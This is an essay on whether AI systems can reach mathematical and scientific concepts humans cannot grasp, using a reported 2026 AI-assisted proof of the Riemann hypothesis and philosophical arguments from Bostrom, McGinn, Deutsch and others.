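Mathematics is a harder test than chess because mathematicians have spent centuries looking for useful concepts and writing them down. Many expected that resolving the Riemann hypothesis would require new ones.

Riemann's zeta function begins with the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

which Riemann extended to nearly all complex numbers *s*. The zeros of the function, the values of *s* where it equals 0, determine how far the number of primes up to *x* can stray from a smooth estimate. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis puts every zero on the line where the real part of *s* is 1/2. The error then grows roughly like *x*^(1/2). A zero with a real part of 7/8 would let it grow roughly like *x*^(7/8). When *x* is 10¹², and ignoring smaller factors, that is the difference between a million and about 32 billion.

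Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026, along with a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. He published it as code for Lean, a proof checker. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that the code filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, and that two independently written kernels accepted it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines.

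The method descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used in the late 1960s on a simpler relative of the problem, which concerns equations in finite number systems. In simplified form, Stepanov limited the number of solutions by building a polynomial that equals zero several times over at each of them. For example, (*x* − 2)³ is zero three times over at *x* = 2. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero *M* times over at each of *N* solutions, then

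*N* × *M* ≤ *D*

A polynomial of degree 60 that is zero five times over at every solution therefore allows at most 12 solutions. The limit is strong because of the number of repeats, called the multiplicity. Mathematicians can find the multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the method did not carry over to the original hypothesis.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got round this. They had been working on a simplified setting that combined two very different ideas, and Alpöge steered the work towards a similar situation for whole numbers. This led them to theta lifts, an established construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. They considered linking theta lifts in a chain, with each lift serving as one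 more repeat. Claude then proposed that, for a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain should have about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million.

According to the Hindustan Times, Alpöge also said Claude had far outpaced him near the end and that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

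MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) presents the chain itself as the creative leap that Claude suggested. Alpöge more specifically credits Claude with the length and describes the chain as something "we" came to examine. The difference matters for the beyond-human claim because, if using theta lifts to stand in for multiplicity is a new concept, it may have come from a person and a machine together. The record of their exchanges could show who proposed what.

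### Old tools or new theory?

Mathematicians judged an earlier proof more quickly. On 6 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that allows zeros off the critical line but keeps them a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. The blogger kwnorton writes in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that the manuscript rules out zeros with real parts above 7/8, and that earlier techniques by Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł contributed to the work. OpenAI also published a 199-page explanation. By 19 October, experts had worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

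Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that the quasi-Riemann proof used many things people "had toyed with" but had not put together. By the tests above, the proof is therefore mainly a new combination, though an extraordinary one. Keating's first impression of the full proof was that it used "completely different ingredients". This suggests that the full proof is not just a longer version of the quasi-Riemann proof, but ingredients that are new to this problem may still be familiar elsewhere. The two efforts were also not entirely separate, since Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz summarises it, begins with a Stepanov-style determinant that OpenAI announced on the same day as the quasi-Riemann proof.

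Most of the tools experts have identified in the full proof already existed. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into a hard estimate and two easier steps. The estimate puts an upper limit on certain sums over primes, using theta lifts, Galois representations (which record the symmetries of equations) and a family of bounds named after Kenkichi Iwasawa. The easier steps show that any zero off the critical line would break this limit. According to Root.cz, Rubinstein has outlined the basic argument in 15 steps, which connect primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is to build objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large.

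An example with whole numbers shows why this combination is powerful. A number divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 is a multiple of 2,310, so if it is also smaller than 2,310 and not negative, it must be 0. Number theorists have long used this kind of argument. The candidate for a new concept is therefore only one part of the proof, the use of a very long chain of theta lifts as a substitute for multiplicity.

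Whether that counts as theory building depends partly on what mathematicians mean by theory. In his 2000 essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Timothy Gowers contrasted people who build theories with people who mainly solve problems. He defended the second group, arguing that the important ideas in subjects like combinatorics are often general principles that nobody states as theorems. By that standard, a reusable way of imitating multiplicity could be a major conceptual advance even if it never became a broad new framework.

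In March 2026, according to Understanding AI, Terence Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure that a proof of the hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In mid-October, 35 days before the announcement, he thought it needed "something beyond current AI" and might come in 2050. The timing was wrong, but the March prediction may have been right. The proof connects the distribution of primes with a chain of theta lifts, which would count as a new connection but leaves open whether the proof also involves a new type of mathematics.

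*An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, a column in The New Indian Express, attributes a harsher judgment to Tao after the proof, that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, as if someone had strip-mined a landscape. The column does not date the remark. The remark is about what people had learned from the proof, not what the proof contains.

The mathematicians who commented in the days after the announcement mostly declined to judge the proof's originality. James Maynard of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much was deep theory building and how much used existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, said that mathematicians knew it was correct but did not know what it was. Radziwiłł was more critical and told Quanta that the proof did not answer the question "why?" at all, according to The Algorithmic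 Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. These comments concern a 17-million-line file that nobody could read, so they are weak evidence for or against a new concept.

The method also proves the generalised version of the original hypothesis, and on 29 November Axiom Math extended it to zeta functions of two further kinds of number system, assuming three published theorems. But these problems are closely related to the original one. The case for calling the chain of theta lifts a concept would be much stronger if it solved a problem unrelated to zeta functions.

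People may also prove the Riemann hypothesis another way. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and said it took a completely different approach. If Masullo completes it, he will have shown that the hypothesis can be proved without a machine's concept, though Claude's proof might still contain one.

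### From 17 million lines to six pages

The first version of the proof was far too long for anyone to read, but a rewrite five days later removed more than 99 per cent of the lines. Most of the original length therefore came from how Alpöge and Claude had written the proof rather than from the difficulty of the theorem, so the length does not show that the ideas were beyond people. Alpöge said on 24 November that the code "is full of garbage" and that he expected a much simpler route to make most of the argument unnecessary.

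Even a long proof can be within human reach. Mathematicians needed more than 10,000 pages of journal articles to classify the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, and no single person wrote or checked all of them. By comparison, Root.cz reports that two accounts of the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical language, both written largely by AI, are 1,155 and 1,687 pages long.

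An editor can shorten a proof by deleting steps it never needed, or by naming a recurring pattern and referring to it by that name. Only the second method has much to do with concepts. If a 200-line argument appears 1,000 times, it takes up 200,000 lines. Stating it once and citing it in one line each time takes only 1,200. A good concept saves work in the same way, by letting a thinker reuse a piece of reasoning without repeating it.

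The compact code might therefore be a good place to look for new concepts. Researchers could replace every use of each definition with the full text it stands for and measure how much longer the proof becomes. They could then ask number theorists whether they recognised the definitions that shortened the proof most. A definition that saved many thousands of lines and no expert had seen would be a strong candidate. Some useful definitions would probably be technical conveniences, as in any large computer program, so experts would still have to judge whether each one explained anything.

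The short explanations written so far leave out the part where a new concept is most likely to be. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Holtz (2026) derives the hypothesis from a single inequality about primes but does not prove the inequality. The derivation samples a weighted sum at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256, ...) and shows that a zero off the line would eventually push the average above a fixed rate of growth. MeteoWeb reports that the note is six pages long and relies only on results published before Alpöge's announcement. Rubinstein's guide, which ran to 265 pages by 22 November, reduces a similar inequality to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove them. In both cases the missing argument is in the Lean code, along with the long chain of theta lifts.

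So the compression shows that a proof can look incomprehensible without being beyond people. Parts of this one are still difficult, but specialists have had only a few weeks with it, so it's too early to tell whether people can grasp every idea in it. Whether any concept could be beyond people in principle is a separate question.

Mathematicians could settle much of this by adapting the grandmaster experiment. One group of number theorists would study the chain of theta lifts through a few worked cases, and another would spend the same time on other recent methods. Both groups would then try new problems without help from Claude. If the first group solved problems that the second could not, the chain would pass the test that Schut and colleagues set for chess, with the comparison group their study lacked.

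## Could a digital system reach concepts that humans cannot grasp?

A number theorist who studied Claude's chain of theta lifts and then used it on a new problem would have learned a concept from a machine. A more radical possibility is that people could never grasp some concepts, however well a machine explained them. No experiment can establish this directly, because people might understand a concept that nobody grasps today if it were taught better. So both sides of the debate rely on general arguments about where a mind's limits come from.

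The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known description of minds above the human level. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the three kinds he describes. A speed superintelligence does what people do but faster, a collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* adds that this last kind is at least as fast as a typical human mind. Bostrom thinks each kind could eventually lead to the others. If so, people might benefit from a concept without ever grasping it themselves, by building a machine that does.

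*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) compares people with chimpanzees, which cannot understand human philosophy or the complexities of human society. People may be just as unable to understand the concerns of a much more capable mind. Bostrom suggests that this limit might even be why philosophers have not settled many of their oldest questions.

The comparison between chimpanzees and humans shows that a mind can have limits it doesn't notice, but not that another kind of mind could grasp concepts humans can't. Chimpanzees lack grammatical language, which explains much of the gap between them and humans. Nobody has identified a comparable ability that humans lack.

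### Concepts built on senses

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more specific reason to expect such an ability. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) divides a mind into five layers, from the bottom up: neurons or computer code, sensory modalities such as sight, concepts, thoughts that combine concepts, and deliberation, which uses sequences of thoughts to solve problems.

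In this theory, a sensory modality is a stack of detectors, not just a sensor such as a camera or a microphone. Each detector works on the output of the one below, so a visual system detects edges before shapes. The stack can also run in reverse to produce mental images. A concept is a pattern, drawn from many experiences, that works in both directions. Someone with the concept "red" can recognise a red tulip and imagine red grass.

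Yudkowsky uses addition to explain why the lower layers matter. A computer chip adds two 32-digit binary numbers by applying a few rules to the digits. A programmer who didn't know those rules would have to store every sum separately, in a list of 2³² × 2³² entries, or about 18 billion billion. In the same way, a mind with the right sense can easily find facts that another mind has to work out case by case. Someone who pictures a journey from A to C through B, for example, can see that the traveller has passed B and doesn't need to store this as a separate fact.

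An AI would therefore need senses, but not necessarily human ones. Yudkowsky suggested a sense for computer code, which programmers lack, so they have to rely on slow abstract reasoning. A system with such a sense might write better programs than people even if it were less intelligent in general. It might also form concepts about programs that no programmer has.

The history of language models supports only part of this theory. The models take in code directly and learn their own layers of features from it, which gives them something like a sense for code. Yudkowsky expected programmers to build such senses by hand. People born blind understand a good deal about colour, so a missing sense doesn't always mean a missing concept. A new sense might make some concepts much easier to form without making them impossible for those who lack it.

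### Cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that some concepts are beyond people. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though that property is real.

McGinn imagines a creature whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, as the philosopher David Hume thought human ideas were. This creature might notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never understand the explanation because it could not think about atoms. This is the purest form of embodiment cap, because the creature's senses set the limit of its concepts.

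People escape this condition by forming hypotheses about things they cannot perceive. For example, they can arrive at the concept of a molecule by imagining something like a visible object but far smaller. McGinn thinks this method fails for the link between the brain and consciousness. People perceive the brain as an object in space, and nothing spatial seems to explain an experience. Through introspection, they are aware of the experience but not of its dependence on the brain. Hypotheses don't help either, because scientists introduce them to explain what they observe in the brain, and they don't observe consciousness there.

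According to McGinn, more intelligence of the same kind would not solve the problem. *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's ideas in the London Review of Books, says that people are either not smart enough or "smart in the wrong way", and that these may amount to the same thing. The difference matters for machines, because a developer can enlarge a system that is not smart enough, but one that is smart in the wrong way needs a different method of forming concepts.

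McGinn suggests that this method might be the one people use to form mathematical concepts, which don't seem to depend on perception or introspection. A mind that formed all its concepts this way might understand the link easily. Having few senses could then be an advantage, which reverses the usual argument about embodiment. But a language model learns its concepts of the brain and of experience from people, who formed them through perception and introspection. If the inheritance claim is true, the model might inherit the human limit along with the concepts.

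### Are people universal explainers?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone could explain. He bases this partly on the theory of computation, which holds that a simple computer can carry out any calculation that a more complex one can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil can do the same. A more advanced mind might therefore be faster or remember more, but people can make up the difference with better tools. On this view, chimpanzees differ from people in kind rather than degree, because they don't create explanations at all.

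McGinn denies that someone who can grasp one concept can in principle grasp them all. People cannot form the concept of what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes, although the experience is not complicated. Deutsch's supporters can reply that people lack only the experience, since they can explain how echolocation works. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to what people can explain, and they might be able to explain everything and still lack some concepts.

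Time and memory are also a bigger obstacle than the theory suggests. Kelly (2017) points out in *The AI Cargo Cult* that different computers are equivalent only if one ignores the time and storage they need. If a model performs a trillion simple operations to produce one word, a person doing one operation a second would need almost 32,000 years to reproduce it by hand. Even then, the person might have followed the steps without understanding the result, just as a clerk can copy out a contract in an unfamiliar language.

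A more modest objection is that people may be able to express a concept but not hold it in mind. Bostrom accepts that a superior mind's concepts might all be expressible in finite sentences of human language. His comparison is with the inability to visualise a sphere in 200 dimensions. Mathematicians can define the surface of one in a line:

*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*₂₀₀² = 1

They can also work out its properties. In *n* dimensions, volume grows with the *n*th power of the radius, so the share of the volume in the outermost 1 per cent of the radius is 1 − 0.99^*n*. A peel that thin would make up 3 per cent of a three-dimensional orange and 87 per cent of a 200-dimensional one. Anyone who knows some algebra can check the second figure, even though nobody can picture such an orange.

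The sphere is manageable because its dimensions are all alike, so one rule covers them. A concept is harder to grasp when its parts differ and affect one another. Suppose a system has learned to recognise an illness from 27 blood measurements, each either high or low. In an easy version, the measurements form nine groups of three, and a group is disturbed if at least two of its measurements are high. The nine groups form three sets of three, and a set is disturbed if at least two of its groups are. The patient is ill if at least two of the sets are disturbed. A doctor could name the groups and sets and reach a diagnosis in 13 small judgments (nine, then three, then one), never considering more than three things at a time.

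In a hard version, the measurements interact in ways that no grouping captures, and the shortest full statement of the rule is a list of all 2²⁷ combinations, or about 134 million. Reading one a second without a break would take more than four years. People could still express the rule, and a doctor could look up any patient on a computer. But the doctor could not use the illness as a single idea in further reasoning, as a chess player uses the concept of a fork.

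A rule of 134 million entries is hardly an abstraction, since it leaves nothing out, and a machine might also have to store it as a list. The best candidates for concepts that humans cannot grasp are somewhere between the two versions. They would be compact enough for a machine to use as units, but people could not divide them into parts small enough to hold in mind. It is unknown whether many useful concepts are like this. Mathematicians and scientists have been very good at finding such divisions, but they would know only about the cases where they succeeded.

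Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, separate two things "grasp" can mean in this dispute, being able to produce a true theory and having an intuitive sense of it. Physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to predict how a particle behaves, even if nobody can intuitively grasp how it could be in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn shows at most that people would lack an intuitive sense of the true theory of consciousness, not that they could never find it. They don't claim that people can find every true theory, only that McGinn's argument fails to rule it out.

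Deutsch's view is therefore most plausible for theories that people can state, test and use with the help of tools. It is much less plausible for concepts that a person has to think with fluently, because someone who must consult a computer at every step can get the right answers and still not see which question to ask next.

### Is there a ladder to climb?

Other critics reject the picture of minds on higher and lower levels. They argue that intelligence belongs to a particular body in a particular situation, so a machine cannot simply have more of it. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet suggested that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days, because human intelligence develops with human senses, reflexes and culture. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists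 the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among four common fallacies about AI.

The writer Kevin Kelly similarly argues that people think with their whole bodies, including the gut's nervous system, so a mind running on silicon would think differently. He also denies that there is a single scale of intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are more intelligent than people.

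One can reject a single scale of intelligence without appealing to the body. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, do so by asking how anyone could combine many abilities into one score. The invented scores below, out of 10, illustrate the difficulty.

| | Proving theorems | Understanding a scene | Handling tools | Average with equal weights | Average with 60% on theorems and 20% on each of the others |
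|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 9 | 9 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AI system | 10 | 7 | 2 | 6.3 | 7.8 |

Which mind ranks highest depends on which set of weights we use, and neither set is obviously right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, sometimes within a single subject. If so, one surprising mistake or one brilliant proof is little evidence of a system's general ability.

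This is a good argument against ranking minds, but a weak one against the possibility of concepts that humans cannot grasp. A system that scored higher than people on every ability would rank above them however the abilities were weighted. Kelly doubts that one machine could do this, because engineers have to trade one strength for another. That is true for a fixed amount of hardware, but a data centre, unlike a skull, has room for more specialised parts. More importantly, a machine needs to surpass people in only one subject to have a concept that they cannot grasp. Kelly himself predicts entirely new ways of thinking, and compares them to aircraft with propellers and fixed wings, which fly in a way that no animal does.

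The point about bodies is more serious. If a mind's concepts depend on its situation, a system that encounters only documents might develop excellent concepts about documents and poor ones about roses. The question is then how easily engineers can change the system's situation.

### Senses that people lack

Some animals have senses that people don't, such as sonar or the ability to detect electric and magnetic fields. Bostrom sees no basic obstacle to adding other senses, including infrared vision and the ability to perceive radio signals. Machines and people can already receive such signals through instruments, but people usually have to convert them into something they can see or hear.

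Some cameras record light in more than 200 narrow bands, many of them invisible to people. Converting these recordings into a colour image loses information, because human colour vision depends on three types of cell and the image can show only three measurements at each point. A botanist could display any three of 200 bands as red, green and blue, but there are 1,313,400 possible combinations. A neural network can process all 200 bands at once. It might learn to recognise a fungal infection in roses from a faint pattern across 40 bands, long before the leaves change colour.

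The botanist could still learn what the pattern means by waiting to see which roses become ill. People could name, test and use the network's concept, but never perceive it in a leaf. Physicists are in a similar position with quantum theory, and people would probably come to understand most machine concepts based on new senses in this way.

In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, the biologist Michael Levin argues that people have too narrow an idea of what a body does. He points out that cells and organs solve problems in spaces that are hard for people to visualise, such as the range of possible chemical states of a liver. Evolution gave people senses and muscles mainly for moving in three dimensions. An artificial system that continuously read and adjusted the chemistry of living tissue would sense and act in one of these other spaces, and it might develop concepts of health and injury as directly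 as a child develops concepts of pushing and falling. Levin offers this as a way to think about bodies, not as a finding, and nobody has shown that such concepts would be better than a physiologist's.

However, instruments don't make experiments faster. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking, because the existing data are incomplete and contradictory. Cells also take days, months or years to respond to a treatment. Simulations run faster only because they leave things out, and researchers still have to check them against the real thing.

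Suppose a project needs ten rounds of work, each with two months of thinking and ten months of growing plants, so that it takes ten years. If a machine thinks a thousand times as fast, the thinking in each round takes about an hour and a half, but the project still takes more than eight years. A better concept could help more than speed. If it let the machine choose experiments so well that three rounds were enough, the project would take two and a half years.

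Kelly underestimates what thought can do in one respect. Old data can support conclusions that nobody has drawn, as Don Swanson showed when he inferred from published studies that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, and good ideas reduce the number of experiments needed. But when two theories fit all the existing data, someone has to make a new observation to choose between them.

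### A permanent cap or a delay?

McGinn distinguishes relative closure, where some types of mind cannot grasp a concept, from absolute closure, where no possible mind can. Armadillos' closure to arithmetic is relative, because humans can grasp it. If machines could not grasp some concepts because they lack bodies, that limit would also be relative, since people already have those concepts. It would last only as long as developers built systems without the necessary senses or actions.

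Machines have an advantage over people because an engineer can attach a new sensor to a computer and retrain the network, while a person cannot grow a new sense. Even if the body is part of a concept, engineers could build a suitable body and keep it connected to the computer. A limit on the concepts a machine can reach could be permanent only if a concept required something that no engineer could supply.

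Concepts of conscious experience are the most plausible example of concepts that some minds cannot grasp. McGinn holds that nobody can form the concept of a type of experience without having had it, so a person born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red. The studies of blind people don't contradict this, because they tested knowledge of the colours of things, not of what it is like to see them. If McGinn is right and artificial systems can't be conscious, they would never fully have concepts such as the scent of a rose as a person experiences it, though they might still predict perfectly who would enjoy it.

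A limit on the concepts a digital system can reach seems least likely in mathematics. Lakoff and Núñez trace mathematical ideas to bodily experience, while McGinn regards them as independent of perception. The mathematical proofs of 2026 came largely from systems without bodies, which shows that such systems can use advanced mathematical concepts. Those concepts may still derive partly from bodily experience, since the systems had learned from mathematicians who have bodies. If a metaphor of containers once helped people to think of sets, a model can learn about sets from the mathematics that resulted.

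Any cap would therefore vary by subject:

| Subject | What its concepts mainly require | Likely effect of low embodiment |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Definitions and proofs | Little or none |
| Software | Running programs and seeing the results | Little or none |
| Biology and materials | Measurements and experiments | A delay, which laboratories can shorten |
| Touch and grip | Contact with objects | A cap until robots or good sensors supply the data |
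| What an experience is like | Perhaps the experience itself | Possibly a permanent cap |

A delay can still matter a lot. If useful robots took another thirty years to arrive, a generation of systems might have extraordinary concepts of number but only crude concepts of cloth.

### The long-term future

The long-run outcome depends on whether machines inherit human abstractions and whether low embodiment limits the concepts they can form. Both answers could vary by subject, so the future might combine several of these cases.

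| | Would people and machines share concepts? | Could machine concepts outrun human understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstractions inherited, no lasting cap | Yes at first, but less as machines add their own | Yes, in almost any subject |
| Human abstractions inherited, lasting cap | Largely | Mainly in mathematics and software |
| Human abstractions not inherited, no lasting cap | Only where the world or the task leads both to the same ones | Yes, and people might not notice |
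| Human abstractions not inherited, lasting cap | Very little | Only in a few formal subjects |

If a digital system builds new concepts from those it inherited from humans, it could explain them to people step by step, as someone can explain a zebra as a horse with stripes. The explanation might be very long, but each step would start from something familiar. People would need new words for these concepts, as Been Kim and colleagues have proposed.

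A system that didn't inherit human concepts could use the same words as people for different concepts. A gardener and a machine might agree on whether nearly every rose is healthy, even though the machine has learned to respond to something else that usually goes with health. They would discover the difference only when they met an unusual rose. New senses could cause the same problem even in a system that began with human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that two learners can translate each other's natural latents only if they make the same predictions about the same observations. A machine that observes 200 bands of light and a person who sees three colours don't meet that condition, although sharing the measurements would help.

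Human understanding could fall behind even if Deutsch is right that nothing is beyond it. Suppose machines form 50 useful concepts a year in some field, and a specialist can learn ten. After ten years there are 500 concepts, and the specialist knows 100. Five specialists could cover them all if the concepts were independent. But if each concept depended on the earlier ones, a newcomer would need 50 years to reach the point that the machines reached in ten. Someone with a 40-year career would never get there, which would be much the same as being unable to grasp the later concepts.

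People could still benefit from concepts they don't understand. A proof checker can confirm a theorem, and a clinical trial can show that a treatment works, even if nobody grasps the idea behind it. It would be harder to benefit from such concepts in subjects where human judgment is the only test. If a machine proposed a new concept of a fair agreement that people could not follow, they would have to trust the machine or do without the concept.

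People might change too. Levin expects implants to give some of them new senses and new ways of thinking within a decade or two, though the technology hardly exists. Bostrom hopes that technology will eventually extend human intelligence, and argues that everyone should have access to it, not only a small elite. If that happened, people might be able to grasp some concepts that are now too large for a human mind, and the gap between people and machines would depend partly on who had the technology.

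How much physical action matters depends mainly on whether the cap is real. If it isn't, machines could form concepts of the physical world from records and simulations, and would need laboratories mostly to test those concepts. If it is, their concepts of touch, materials and living things would improve only as fast as robots and instruments gave them experience. Mathematics could then advance much faster than medicine, which depends on experiments.

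Machines could rely on people for some of the physical work. Levin observes that language models already have a powerful kind of body in the people who act on what they write. A model can suggest an experiment, and a scientist can carry it out and report the result. Even if there is a real cap on the concepts machines can reach, this would weaken it, but slowly, and only for things that people can measure or describe. People would also keep some control over which concepts machines could develop, because they would decide which experiments to run. They would lose much of that control if machines began running the laboratories.
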